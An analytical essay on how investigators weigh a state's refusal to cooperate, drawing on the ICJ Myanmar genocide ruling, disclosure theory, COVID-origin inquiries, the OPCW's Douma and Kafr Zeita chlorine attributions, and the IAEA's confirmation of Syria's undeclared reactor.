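In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice treated Myanmar's failure to cooperate as a separate question of evidence. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), the court applied the Corfu Channel rule and drew inferences more freely where Myanmar had controlled information, denied investigators access or failed to investigate. It did not shift the burden of proof to Myanmar. The evidence still had to be "fully conclusive", and an intent to destroy the group had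 to be the only reasonable inference from it.

The judges considered the UN reports together with witness testimony, satellite images and other documents. They rejected The Gambia's claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). They found that the evidence supported an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths but did not fix a total, as Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports.

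The six judges who dissented from the genocide finding thought the majority had not ruled out other reasonable explanations and had weakened the test by piling up evidence about context. Myanmar had argued that the evidence fitted counter-insurgency, collective punishment or the forced removal of the Rohingya.

Myanmar's refusal to cooperate does little to settle the disagreement over whether it meant to destroy the Rohingya or to massacre some villagers and drive out the rest. A government would hide its orders just as carefully in either case. The refusal supports the finding that soldiers committed atrocities, but other evidence had already established that. The finding about intent has to rest on other evidence, including the attacks on children, the sexual violence, the selective burning of Rohingya villages and the military's hate campaign on Facebook.

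The court also found that Myanmar had broken a 2020 order to preserve evidence. Myanmar must report within two years on what it has done to restore the Rohingya's position, or on compensation where restoration is impossible. Its government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

### Why silence might signal guilt

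Economists have a more general argument for reading silence as guilt. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of it about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it to buyers. The seller with the best goods will prove their quality. Buyers then think less of everyone who stays silent, which gives the next-best seller a reason to speak up too, and so on until only the seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain by speaking.

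The same reasoning applies to weapons. Suppose five governments have zero, one, two, three and four hidden missiles, and each wants its rivals to believe it has as few as possible. An inspection would reveal the exact number and cost nothing. The government with none invites inspectors at once. Rivals now expect each of the others to have 2.5 missiles on average, so the government with one invites inspectors too. The average among those still refusing rises to three, and the government with two gives in, followed by the government with three. The last government can keep refusing, but everyone knows it has four missiles.

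This argument explains why it is often reasonable to be suspicious of a refusal. But it depends on three conditions that arms inspections rarely meet: disclosure must place little burden on the party, the party must be able to prove its innocence, and it must want people to believe it is innocent.

If an inspection would do enough harm in other ways, even a government with no missiles will refuse it. Suppose an inspection would also reveal where a government keeps its air defences, and each of the five governments considers that as bad as being suspected of three extra missiles. If they all refuse, rivals will suspect each of them of having two. The government with none will still refuse, because it considers revealing its air defences worse than being suspected of having two missiles. Its refusal is therefore not evidence that it has any.

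Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, showed in 1985 that silence need not give a party away if observers are unsure whether it has the information they want. A government that destroyed its weapons and kept few records, as Iraq did, may have no convincing proof to offer.

### When innocent governments refuse

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a weak state that may have built forbidden weapons and a powerful state that may attack it. In this model, an unarmed state does not want to clear its name, because admitting inspectors would reveal that it is defenceless. If it keeps them out, its enemy has to consider that it might be armed. Refusing inspections can therefore serve as a substitute for an arsenal without the expense of building one, and may even reduce the number of states that arm.

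Iraq is the usual example. It kept UN inspectors out for almost four years although it had no significant stock of banned weapons. In 2004, Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his refusal of inspectors. His account fits the theory very well, but he was a prisoner explaining a decision that had ended in disaster, and he may have preferred to sound calculating.

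In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used captured Iraqi records to question whether Iraq was bluffing. In her account, Iraqi leaders feared that admitting past deceptions would bring more punishment and little relief, and they struggled to make their own officials cooperate. Iraq's repeated public denials that it had any weapons give her account some support. Her account and the bluffing account disagree about motive, but in both, Iraq obstructed inspectors for reasons other than protecting a current arsenal.

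In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe another risk of admitting inspectors. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also see enough to help its enemies attack it. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control, and Iraq is one of their cases. To check Iraq's claims, inspectors wanted access to palaces and security offices, the places Saddam Hussein most needed to protect from a coup or an air strike.

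Saddam Hussein had reason to fear the UN inspections. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used them to eavesdrop on his security services. American and British air strikes had hit many of those services' buildings the month before. Iran gives a similar reason today for closing its bombed nuclear sites to inspectors. A government can sincerely object to inspections on security grounds and also be hiding evidence of wrongdoing, so showing that the objection is sincere does not clear the government.

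### Putting numbers on a refusal

How much a refusal should change an estimate of guilt depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often guilty parties refuse than innocent ones. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured how often innocent governments refuse inspections.

How much a refusal to cooperate raises the probability of guilt depends on how often innocent governments also refuse. In a hypothetical group of 100 accused governments, 30 are guilty, and 90 per cent of those, or 27, refuse. If 30 per cent of the 70 innocent governments also refuse, that adds 21 refusals. Guilty governments then account for 27 of the 48 refusals, so a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 30 per cent to about 56 per cent. If 70 per cent of the innocent governments refuse, it rises only to about 36 per cent.

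| How often the innocent refuse | Guilty governments refusing | Innocent governments refusing | Probability of guilt after a refusal | Probability of guilt after consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 7 | 79% | 5% |
| 30% | 27 | 21 | 56% | 6% |
| 70% | 27 | 49 | 36% | 12.5% |

Guilty governments behave the same way in all three rows. The results differ because innocent governments have different reasons to refuse, so an analyst needs to ask both whether a guilty state would refuse and whether an innocent one would. A body that needs only a balance of probabilities could find against a state on the refusal alone in the first two rows, but not in the third.

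The first row suggests that investigators can learn more from a refusal if they ask for something an innocent party could provide with little harm to itself, such as a written inventory, a single interview abroad or a swab from one wall with the machinery covered. An offer of managed access is therefore useful even when the host turns it down. Investigators learn very little when a government rejects a visit to its missile bases, but a government that also rejects a harmless request is harder to excuse.

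In the middle row, a guilty government is three times as likely to refuse as an innocent one, and three independent refusals would raise the probability of guilt to 92 per cent. But a government that turns down three visits because it fears the same air strike has made one decision, so the second and third refusals add almost no evidence of guilt.

A rule that counts refusal against states may also be good policy because it discourages them from keeping investigators out. But a finding based on such a rule is weaker evidence of what happened than one based on witnesses or samples, and the body that publishes a finding should make clear what it is based on.

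### The origin of COVID-19

The World Health Organization's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens faced this problem without a court's power to draw legal inferences. Its report on COVID-19, published on 27 June 2025, found that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had spread to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. Because it lacked the necessary data, the group could not settle the question and could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident.

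The WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China had not provided them, and maintains that it has shared what it has. By the end, one member of the panel had resigned and three others had asked for their names to be removed from the report.

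China's secrecy about its laboratories is some evidence of an accident, because a government covering one up would almost certainly withhold the records. But China also withheld information about the markets, where an animal origin would embarrass it too, and it restricts sensitive information on many other subjects. It might well have refused in either case, so the likelihood ratio is probably not far above one.

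The missing records also limit what anyone can conclude in favour of an animal origin. Researchers could study genetic traces from the Huanan market in Wuhan because Chinese scientists took swabs there in early 2020 and eventually released the data. No comparable set of laboratory records is public. "The weight of available evidence" therefore depends partly on what China chose to release, and a lack of evidence for a laboratory accident does not count against one when nobody has seen the records that might contain it. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all hypotheses must remain on the table, which does not mean they are equally likely.

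## Testing disputed evidence and publishing the result: Douma and Kafr Zeita

A refusal proves little by itself, so investigators usually have to rely on physical evidence, which the accused party often says was planted. Syria's former government and its ally Russia made that claim after dozens of people died in the town of Douma in April 2018.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team tries to establish who carried out a chemical attack after the OPCW's separate Fact-Finding Mission has concluded that one took place or probably did. The team investigated Douma without help from Syria. It got some help from Syria on an earlier attack, at Kafr Zeita in 2016, because President Bashar al-Assad's government fell while the team was still working on that case.

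### How to test a claim of staging

The team starts by listing the ways the evidence could have got there, including the accused government's version. It then works out what traces each version would leave, and looks for a trace that only one of them would leave. A video of people coughing is little help, because both a real attack and a staged one could produce it. Frost on the outside of a gas cylinder is more useful, because it forms when a full cylinder empties quickly but not when someone carries an empty one upstairs.

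Physical samples go to laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests. Two laboratories often analyse the same sample separately, so a mistake by one should show up as a disagreement between their results. They also need control samples. Concrete from down the street shows what is normal in the area, and brass that a laboratory has deliberately exposed to bleach shows what bleach would have done to the metal if someone had used it to fake the evidence.

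The OPCW also sends laboratories samples with known contents, to check their work. In April 2018 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. The laboratory had found BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people, and Lavrov suggested that this had poisoned them and not a Novichok nerve agent. The OPCW explained a few days later that the BZ came from one of its control samples, according to al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). (Al-bab is a website on the Middle East that is sharply critical of people who deny Syria's chemical attacks.)

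One engineer estimates the cylinder's speed and angle of impact from a dent or crater, and another simulates thousands of falls to find the heights and aircraft speeds that would produce such an impact. For Douma, other specialists modelled how the gas would have spread through the building. Toxicologists then compare the symptoms with anonymised witness statements. The team gave most of this work to people who had never worked on the incident before and so had no earlier conclusion to defend.

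### Kafr Zeita

On the evening of 1 October 2016, a yellow gas cylinder hit the ground beside a cave system that rebel fighters were using near Kafr Zeita, about 30 kilometres north of the city of Hama. At least 62 people showed symptoms consistent with chlorine exposure, and nobody died. The former government argued that using chemical weapons in an open valley would have served no military purpose.

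For its report on the Kafr Zeita attack, the OPCW (2026) reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and results from 13 samples. Its investigators took 12 of the samples from the cylinder, which the OPCW had kept in storage since April 2017. The OPCW has no comparable custody record for the six months before that, but a munitions specialist matched the cylinder to photographs taken the morning after the attack.

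| Scenario | What it should have left | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody brought a cylinder from an earlier attack | Old corrosion on the broken valve | Red-brown metal, freshly exposed to chlorine |
| Somebody brought an empty commercial cylinder and filmed actors | Dents from tools or explosives, and no fresh traces of escaping chlorine | Dents from a fast impact, no explosive residue, and the strongest chlorine traces near the valve |
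| Somebody fired the cylinder from the ground | Signs of a rocket motor, or an enormous gun | Neither |
| An aircraft dropped the cylinder | Damage to the nose, and chlorine escaping where it broke | Both, along with a stabilising fin |

The valve provided the best test of whether the evidence had been staged. It was made of brass, an alloy of copper and zinc. Chlorine gas strips zinc from the surface of brass and leaves reddish copper behind. The valve was 62 per cent copper inside but about 95 per cent at its corroded surface. When a forensic laboratory exposed new brass to chlorine gas, it turned the same red-brown as the valve. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid produced only a slight brown tint within a day. Pouring bleach over the cylinder to fake a chlorine release would therefore have produced the wrong colour.

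The red-brown colour also showed roughly when the metal had been exposed to chlorine, because a pale crust soon covers it. The valve of a cylinder from a 2018 attack at Saraqib had visibly changed within two weeks. At Kafr Zeita the metal was still red-brown about 15 hours after the attack, so chlorine had passed over it recently. The team knew of no other reported chlorine attack nearby that could have supplied a recently used cylinder.

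The rust at the neck of the cylinder contained about seven times as much chloride as the rust on its body. A chlorinated fatty acid in the paint was 21 times more concentrated near the neck than further down. Gas escaping from the top would produce both patterns. Bleach can also create the fatty acid, so the paint results alone could not have ruled out a fake.

A ballistics expert calculated from the cylinder's bulging nose that it had hit rocky ground at about 120 metres a second, or 430 kilometres an hour. Another expert simulated more than 40,000 drops and found that a helicopter at full speed would have had to release the cylinder from above 550 metres, and a slow one from above 800 metres. An aeroplane could have produced that impact only by flying unusually slowly at no more than 150 metres. The team thought this highly implausible, and 22 witnesses described a helicopter.

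These results are much stronger together than separately. Somebody could have opened a full cylinder on the ground and left a freshly reddened valve, but that would not have crushed the cylinder's nose. The evidence has weak points. The first photographs came from people in rebel-held territory, although the team checked their locations and digital records, and the comparison with Saraqib relies on only one other cylinder.

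The team also cited the munition's design as evidence that the attack wasn't faked. This was the first known attack with a chlorine cylinder in a metal frame with three fins, a design Syrian forces later used repeatedly. Somebody faking a Syrian attack in 2016 would probably have copied a design the army had already used. This is a good argument against a single fake, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the same people also faked the later attacks.

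#### What access and Syrian documents added

A member of the team entered Syria for the first time in February 2025, and others followed in June and September. In September Syrian officials gave them documents, the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations. The documents included flight records for Hama airbase on the day of the attack. The records list no takeoff at a matching time by an Mi-8/17, the type of transport helicopter that the team thought responsible.

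Experts told the team that leaving a chemical mission out of the official records would fit Syria's secrecy about such flights. This is plausible, but an entry would have strongly confirmed the flight, so its absence must count at least slightly against a flight having taken place. The missing entry barely matters if clerks left out nine chemical flights in ten, but it cuts the odds of a flight from Hama to a tenth of what they were if clerks left out only one in ten. The OPCW had earlier found that a helicopter from Hama dropped chlorine on a hospital at Ltamenah on 25 March 2017. If the base's records for that day also omit the flight, the experts' explanation would be much more credible.

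The team identified Hama as the departure airbase mainly by elimination. Of the 13 airbases within range, rebels held six, and the team knew of no case in which those groups had flown crewed aircraft. It ruled out Aleppo's airport as too close to the front line for such a mission. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17 helicopters at four of the remaining six, and witnesses, including at least five people who tracked military flights to warn civilians, pointed to Hama. The team could not authenticate recordings that supposedly captured the pilot talking to the control tower.

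The evidence that an aircraft dropped chlorine at Kafr Zeita is much stronger than the evidence about where the aircraft took off. Security and logistical problems kept the team from reaching Kafr Zeita, and it expected to find little there after nine years of war damage. Syria's cooperation changed this finding less than one might expect, because the most important evidence had been in OPCW storage since 2017.

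### Douma, April 2018 to January 2023

In early April 2018 Douma was the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta, a district beside Damascus, and about 70,000 people were trapped there. Surrender talks broke down on 6 April and heavy air strikes resumed. Reports of a chemical attack on two buildings began to circulate on the evening of 7 April. The next morning the rebel group in the town, Jaysh al-Islam, negotiated its surrender. Russian officers visited one of the buildings on 9 April, and Russia's defence ministry announced the same day that its people had found no evidence of chemical weapons.

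On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian military sites in response to the attack. The Fact-Finding Mission reached the first building on 21 April and the second on 25 April.

By then three governments had used force over an allegation that no independent investigator had examined on site. Syrian and Russian forces had also taken over the town, and Russian military police were guarding the two buildings. Photographs show that before the inspectors arrived, someone had turned the rooftop cylinder and removed most of its metal frame. The later investigators judged these changes immaterial. The change of control also makes staging by rebels harder to believe, because they would have had only a few days to contaminate the buildings.

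The Fact-Finding Mission published an interim report in July 2018 and its final report on 1 March 2019. It found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon, and concluded that the chemical was probably chlorine gas. It said it was "possible" that two yellow cylinders were the source. Its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

Almost four years later, the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders on Douma (OPCW, 2023). The helicopter came from Dumayr airbase and was under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit. One cylinder broke open on a rooftop and killed 43 people in the building below. The other went through the roof of an empty building, ended up on a bed and leaked slowly.

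### The evidence against Syria at Douma

The team reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, but Syria never let it see the buildings, and it could not examine the cylinders. Syria had said in 2018 that it was storing the cylinders for its own investigation, and an OPCW team photographed one in November 2020. In July 2021, Syria told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed them the month before. The experts had to rely on the earlier mission's measurements, photographs and samples.

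#### Chemistry

Chlorine reacts with compounds called phenols in building materials and attaches chlorine atoms to them one at a time. Bleach can attach three, but according to the chemist the team consulted, only chlorine gas at high concentration will attach a fourth. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol, which has four chlorine atoms, in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder, and in a pillow cover and paint chips from the bedroom.

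Some pesticides also contain tetrachlorophenol, but as a minor impurity in a related compound, and the samples did not contain that compound. A control sample of concrete from 20 metres down the street contained no reportable chlorinated phenols. Concrete from just across the street contained only compounds with one or two chlorine atoms, as the team would expect if the gas had thinned out on its way from the roof.

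One important sample has a weaker chain of custody than the rest. Someone outside the OPCW collected the concrete from under the rooftop cylinder on 8 April, and it did not reach an OPCW-approved laboratory until 24 July, though the team reconstructed who had held it. OPCW inspectors collected the pillow cover and paint chips, so those samples don't have this problem.

Wood provided a separate check. Conifer wood from both buildings contained two compounds that chlorine gas produces together, a fact scientists had not published before the attack. A laboratory also exposed pieces of wood to more chlorine to see how much they could still absorb. The level of one chlorinated compound rose a hundredfold in some pieces but only fivefold in others, which must already have had heavy exposure. In the building where people died, the heavily exposed pieces came from floor level and the others from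 about two metres up. Chlorine gas would leave this pattern because it is two and a half times as heavy as air. Someone faking the evidence by brushing bleach onto the wood would have had to know about the pattern and reproduce it without knowing which pieces the inspectors would take.

#### Impact

In a video filmed about an hour after the attack, the exposed end of the rooftop cylinder looks white. By the next day it was yellow again. The team interpreted the white as frost, which would mean the cylinder had just emptied quickly. The steel bars in the damaged concrete were bent inwards, and scrapes on the cylinder matched a wire mesh on the roof. A ballistics expert calculated that a nose-down impact at 55 metres a second would produce a similar hole.

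The bedroom cylinder is harder to explain. It hit the roof almost flat and needed a speed of at least 50 metres a second to break through. Thrown from the tallest building next door, it would have fallen only 16 metres and reached about 18 metres a second. Engineers dropped a replica from that height onto a copy of the roof, and it did not break through.

But the hole is near one corner of the room, and the cylinder was on a bed by the opposite corner. The team's experts judged it "possible" that the cylinder had bounced there, meaning only that they could not rule it out. A bounce would explain the cylinder's position, but it does not add to the evidence for an air drop.

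#### Deaths

Two independent computer models indicated that chlorine from the rooftop would have reached lethal levels on every floor within three minutes. It would have blocked escape from the third floor after about 20 seconds. Most of the dead were on the first and second floors and the stairs. Syrians had learned to climb to higher ground in a chemical attack because the gas sinks. The team thought that some people in the basement had therefore gone upstairs, not knowing that the cylinder was on the roof.

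The team considered whether somebody had brought the bodies from elsewhere. It saw no wounds on them, which makes shelling an unlikely cause of death. Their stiffness indicated that the people had died no more than 9 to 16 hours before rescuers carried them out, which rules out old corpses. This evidence alone does not exclude the possibility that they died without visible wounds somewhere else that afternoon. The case against that depends on accounts by survivors and rescuers of what happened inside the building.

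### Two inspectors disagree

If the cylinders fell from a great height, an aircraft must have dropped them, and few besides Syria and its allies were flying over Douma. If somebody placed them by hand, the rebels are the obvious suspects. Before the OPCW published its final report, its staff disagreed about whether the cylinders had been dropped or placed.

Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, concluded in a 15-page engineering assessment that both cylinders were more probably placed by hand than dropped from the air. A group of academics sympathetic to the Syrian government's case published a leaked copy in May 2019. According to al-bab, Henderson had apparently done the study without formal approval, and his superiors told him to pass it to the new Investigation and Identification Team because it concerned responsibility for the attack, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate.

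That explanation is not very convincing. The mission was asked whether there had been a chemical attack at all, and the answer also depends partly on whether a cylinder fell through a roof or somebody carried it upstairs. The mission itself had commissioned three outside experts to study the impacts.

Brendan Whelan, an organic chemist, wrote most of the mission's first draft, which ran to more than 100 pages. He worked from Damascus and did not go to Douma. OPCW managers published parts of the draft as a 34-page interim report and held back the rest for further analysis. The OPCW maintains that he and other drafters agreed in writing to the published version.

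In an article defending himself, Whelan (2026) says the final report omitted two findings. German military toxicologists, whom he and two colleagues had met in June 2018, had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths, and trichlorophenol levels in the samples were no higher than in the ordinary environment. In March 2019, six months after leaving the OPCW, he wrote to its Director-General, Fernando Arias. He complained about bias in the investigation but did not dispute that there could have been a chemical attack.

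According to Whelan, Arias did not reply until June, when he reminded Whelan of his secrecy agreement. When Whelan emailed the two colleagues who had been with him in Germany, the head of Arias's office told them "to not engage with this person". Whelan points out that this official had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria. That is a fair reason to want somebody else to handle the complaint, but it is not evidence that the official changed any finding.

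Whelan's supporters sometimes claimed more than he had in his draft. He listed an incident unrelated to chemicals as one possible explanation for the deaths, but did not rule out a chemical attack.

Al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) reports that Arias responded publicly that the OPCW encourages "serious and professional" internal debate and that such differences were normal. In February 2020 an OPCW inquiry accused both men of deliberately breaching confidentiality, although it did not find enough evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's paper. Arias told member states that the two had incomplete information about the investigation and that their conclusions were wrong. He may have been right that they knew little of the later work, which continued for months after Whelan left. But readers could not check this, because the OPCW had not published the work in full.

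### The tribunal ruling

Whelan challenged his punishment, a formal censure and a lifetime ban from working at the OPCW, before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears staff disputes at many international bodies. The tribunal found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges and had denied him due process. Almassian reports in *Whistleblower Vindicated* that it set aside the disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. Whelan had asked for €350,000. Few people noticed the ruling until he wrote about it in spring 2026.

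The tribunal did not decide what happened at Douma. Almassian, whose programme presented the ruling as a vindication, and al-bab, which is hostile to Whelan, agree on this. An employer can punish somebody unfairly whether or not his scientific criticism is correct, so the ruling is not evidence about the cylinders.

The case did bring documents to light. ScheerPost's *Highly Protected* (2026), an article sympathetic to Whelan, reports that the OPCW admitted in the proceedings that it had concealed both the German toxicologists' advice and the fact that it had consulted them. Whelan presents this as confirmation of a cover-up. The OPCW routinely keeps its experts anonymous to protect them from outside pressure. That is a good reason to withhold the toxicologists' identities, but it does not explain why the final report could not include an anonymous summary of their views.

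### Which objections remain

Henderson's objection has had the fullest answer. The 2023 team considered his paper and asked two specialists who had never worked on the case to assess the impacts. It concluded that the damage to the cylinders did not fit placement by hand. The drop tests also ruled out a fall from a neighbouring building. The experts still disagree about the height from which the rooftop cylinder fell, because they cannot tell whether it hit a wall first. That leaves the helicopter's altitude uncertain but gives little support to the idea that somebody carried the cylinder there.

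The team also answered most of Whelan's objection about trichlorophenol. The control sample and the compound with four chlorine atoms are both evidence against ordinary background contamination. But the chemistry section of the Douma report lists the compounds and where they were found, not their concentrations. Whelan's claim was about concentrations, so an outside chemist cannot settle it from the published text.

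The German opinion remains the OPCW's most serious unanswered problem. If Whelan describes it correctly, it rejected chlorine as the cause of death. The 2023 team gave accounts from 55 people to a new toxicologist, who found them consistent with a sudden, very high dose of chlorine. The toxicology section of the team's report does not mention the German opinion or explain why the new expert reached a different view. The team also lists constricted pupils among the victims' symptoms but does not explain how chlorine would have caused them. Doctors usually associate constricted pupils with nerve agents, which the laboratories did not find.

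Whelan probably goes too far in believing that publishing the German opinion would have reversed the final report's conclusions. The toxicologists were judging what killed people, and their opinion does not explain the chlorine traces in both buildings or the holes in the roofs. If they were right, 43 people died of something else in a building that had just filled with chlorine, and nobody has identified a plausible alternative. The finding that aircraft dropped chlorine on Douma is well supported. Chlorine very likely caused all 43 deaths too, but that conclusion depends more on an expert judgement that the OPCW has not fully opened to criticism.

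### Publishing a finding that others can check

#### Dissent

Six judges openly disagreed with the International Court of Justice's genocide finding against Myanmar, so nobody needed to leak their views. In its final report of March 2019, the OPCW could likewise have used two pages to say that one inspector thought somebody had placed the cylinders by hand, that some toxicologists doubted that chlorine had killed the victims, and why the mission disagreed with them. Russia would certainly have quoted those pages, but it made full use of the leaks anyway, and the leaks also let critics say that the OPCW had hidden something.

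#### Data

The Kafr Zeita report is easier to check than the Douma one because it gives the chloride levels, the copper percentages and the speeds and angles from the simulations, so a chemist or an engineer can look for mistakes. The three expert reports that the Fact-Finding Mission commissioned on the Douma impacts are still not public. The OPCW passes its evidence to a UN body that prepares criminal cases over Syria, and prosecutors may eventually use it, but this does not help anyone who has to judge the finding now.

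Some of the secrecy protects nobody. The OPCW blacked out the name of Syria's former president throughout the Kafr Zeita report, even in the sentence saying that he fled the country on 8 December 2024.

#### Witnesses

The strongest argument for secrecy is that it protects witnesses. Several sources told the Douma team that doctors, nurses and rescuers had faced threats. Some people destroyed evidence before leaving the town because they feared that soldiers would search them. The team did not approach potential witnesses if it thought contact would endanger them.

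Removing names often doesn't protect witnesses, because a detailed account of who stood on which staircase can identify the speaker. An investigating body can still publish how it found its witnesses, how many had already spoken to the same organisation, and how many saw an event themselves. Laboratory results and simulation files rarely identify a witness, so protecting witnesses is a poor reason to withhold those files and results.

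#### Confidence

The OPCW applied a single standard, reasonable grounds, to every part of both findings, although some parts have much better support than others. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful reader of the Kafr Zeita report is 97 per cent sure that an aircraft dropped chlorine. If it did, the reader is 95 per cent sure that the aircraft was Syrian, and if it was Syrian, 85 per cent sure that it came from Hama. The reader should be only about 78 per cent sure of the whole account. If a fact-finding body stated its confidence in each step, readers could see which part a new document weakens. The missing entry in the Hama flight records, for instance, weakens the claim about the airbase but hardly affects the chemical evidence.

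#### Timing

The attribution for Douma came almost five years after the attack, and the one for Kafr Zeita more than nine. Some of the delay was unavoidable, but at Douma it meant that the governments involved had committed themselves long before the evidence had been gathered. The United States, Britain and France had bombed Syria over the alleged attack and could not easily have accepted a finding that none took place. Russia had announced its own verdict within two days, so a powerful government was going to accuse the OPCW of deciding in advance whatever it concluded.

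Investigators can partly protect themselves by publishing their scenarios, and the tests they plan for each, before any results arrive. Critics can then propose a missing scenario or a better test while there is still time to add it, and can later check whether the investigators changed the tests after seeing the results. The OPCW could have done this for Douma in the spring of 2018, after Syria and Russia had publicly called the attack a fake but before the OPCW's laboratories had reported.

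## How earlier findings fared once Syria opened its sites

When Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024, his successors gained access to the sites, files and witnesses that he had kept from inspectors for years. Syria is therefore one of the few countries where anyone can compare what inspectors concluded from outside with what they later found inside. Syrian documents changed the Kafr Zeita finding only slightly. But the new access settled a much older dispute over a building that Israel bombed in 2007 and partly settled another over the chemical weapons Syria declared in 2013.

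### The bombed building at Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a large building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour and other accounts call al-Kibar. Within weeks, satellite images showed workers razing the ruins, and a new building soon covered the spot. In April 2008 the United States said publicly that Syria had been building a nuclear reactor there with North Korean help.

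Syria denied any undeclared nuclear work and said the building had been a missile-related military site. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. The site then stayed shut for 18 years, according to Zappei (2026) in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*.

The agency set out its case in May 2011. Images from before the raid showed a building whose size and layout resembled those of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, the type North Korea runs at Yongbyon. A pumping station on the river could have supplied enough water to cool such a reactor. Samples from the 2008 visit contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium had come from Israeli bombs, but the agency thought this unlikely because the particles did not have the composition or shape it would expect from munitions.

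Each of these clues was fairly weak by itself, since a missile plant may also need a lot of water. But Syria needed a separate explanation for each, while a reactor explained them all. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. In June 2011 its board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

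### Fuel rods behind a wall

In 2024, while Assad was still in power, IAEA inspectors took samples at three other places linked to the reactor. Shetty reports in *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) that samples from one of them contained many particles of processed natural uranium. Some of the particles were consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, granted the agency unrestricted access in June 2025.

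The decisive evidence came from a site that Syria reported to the IAEA in a letter of 17 July 2026. Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, of which 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said they had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

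*Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that, before the agency published any figures, American officials told the news site Axios that the material was yellowcake, a refined form of uranium ore. The correction matters because yellowcake is an early product that can go into several kinds of fuel, while clad metal rods are finished reactor fuel. A reactor like the one at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so Syria had roughly one full load.

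Excavation at Dair Alzour uncovered cooling infrastructure that the agency cautiously called "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". The pipes alone would not have settled the dispute. The 55 tonnes of fuel rods come much closer to settling it, because they could not have come from Israeli bombs. The agency also identified the plant in Syria where workers had made the fuel.

None of this shows what the reactor was for. In *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, Murphy (2026) reports Grossi as saying that it was almost complete and of a type that produces weapons material very efficiently, but that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, saw no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and suggested that the reactor might have been meant to make plutonium for North Korea. The undeclared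 facilities the agency listed did not include a plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, which a bomb-maker would have needed. North Korea had such a plant, which fits Kelley's suggestion, but Syria might have planned one that it never built.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board agreed by consensus to end its 2011 finding of Syrian non-compliance (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*). Excavation was still under way, and a week earlier the agency had also been waiting for sample results from two other sites, where inspectors had seen no nuclear material or equipment. The board could close the case anyway because its finding concerned Syria's failure to report and cooperate, and Syria had now supplied the missing reports.

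The IAEA reached its "very likely" finding almost four years after the raid. Confirmation took another 15 years and came less than eight weeks after Syria sent its letter.

### Syria's chemical declaration

In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Ghouta, the district that includes Douma. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and an international operation removed and destroyed them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

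The OPCW could therefore check most of what Syria had listed, but it never accepted the list as complete. The OPCW's monthly report for May, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), counts 26 questions that inspectors had raised about the declaration since 2014, seven of which they had resolved. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, and were all still open when the Security Council discussed the August report. The count is only a rough measure of progress, because one question may concern a single laboratory and another hundreds of tonnes of agent.

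Assad's government insisted that it had no chemical weapons left. In July 2023 Britain told the Security Council that several hundred tonnes of chemical agent were still unaccounted for, as recorded in the United Nations' *Syria's Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*. The OPCW was also unable to arrange a new round of talks with Syria.

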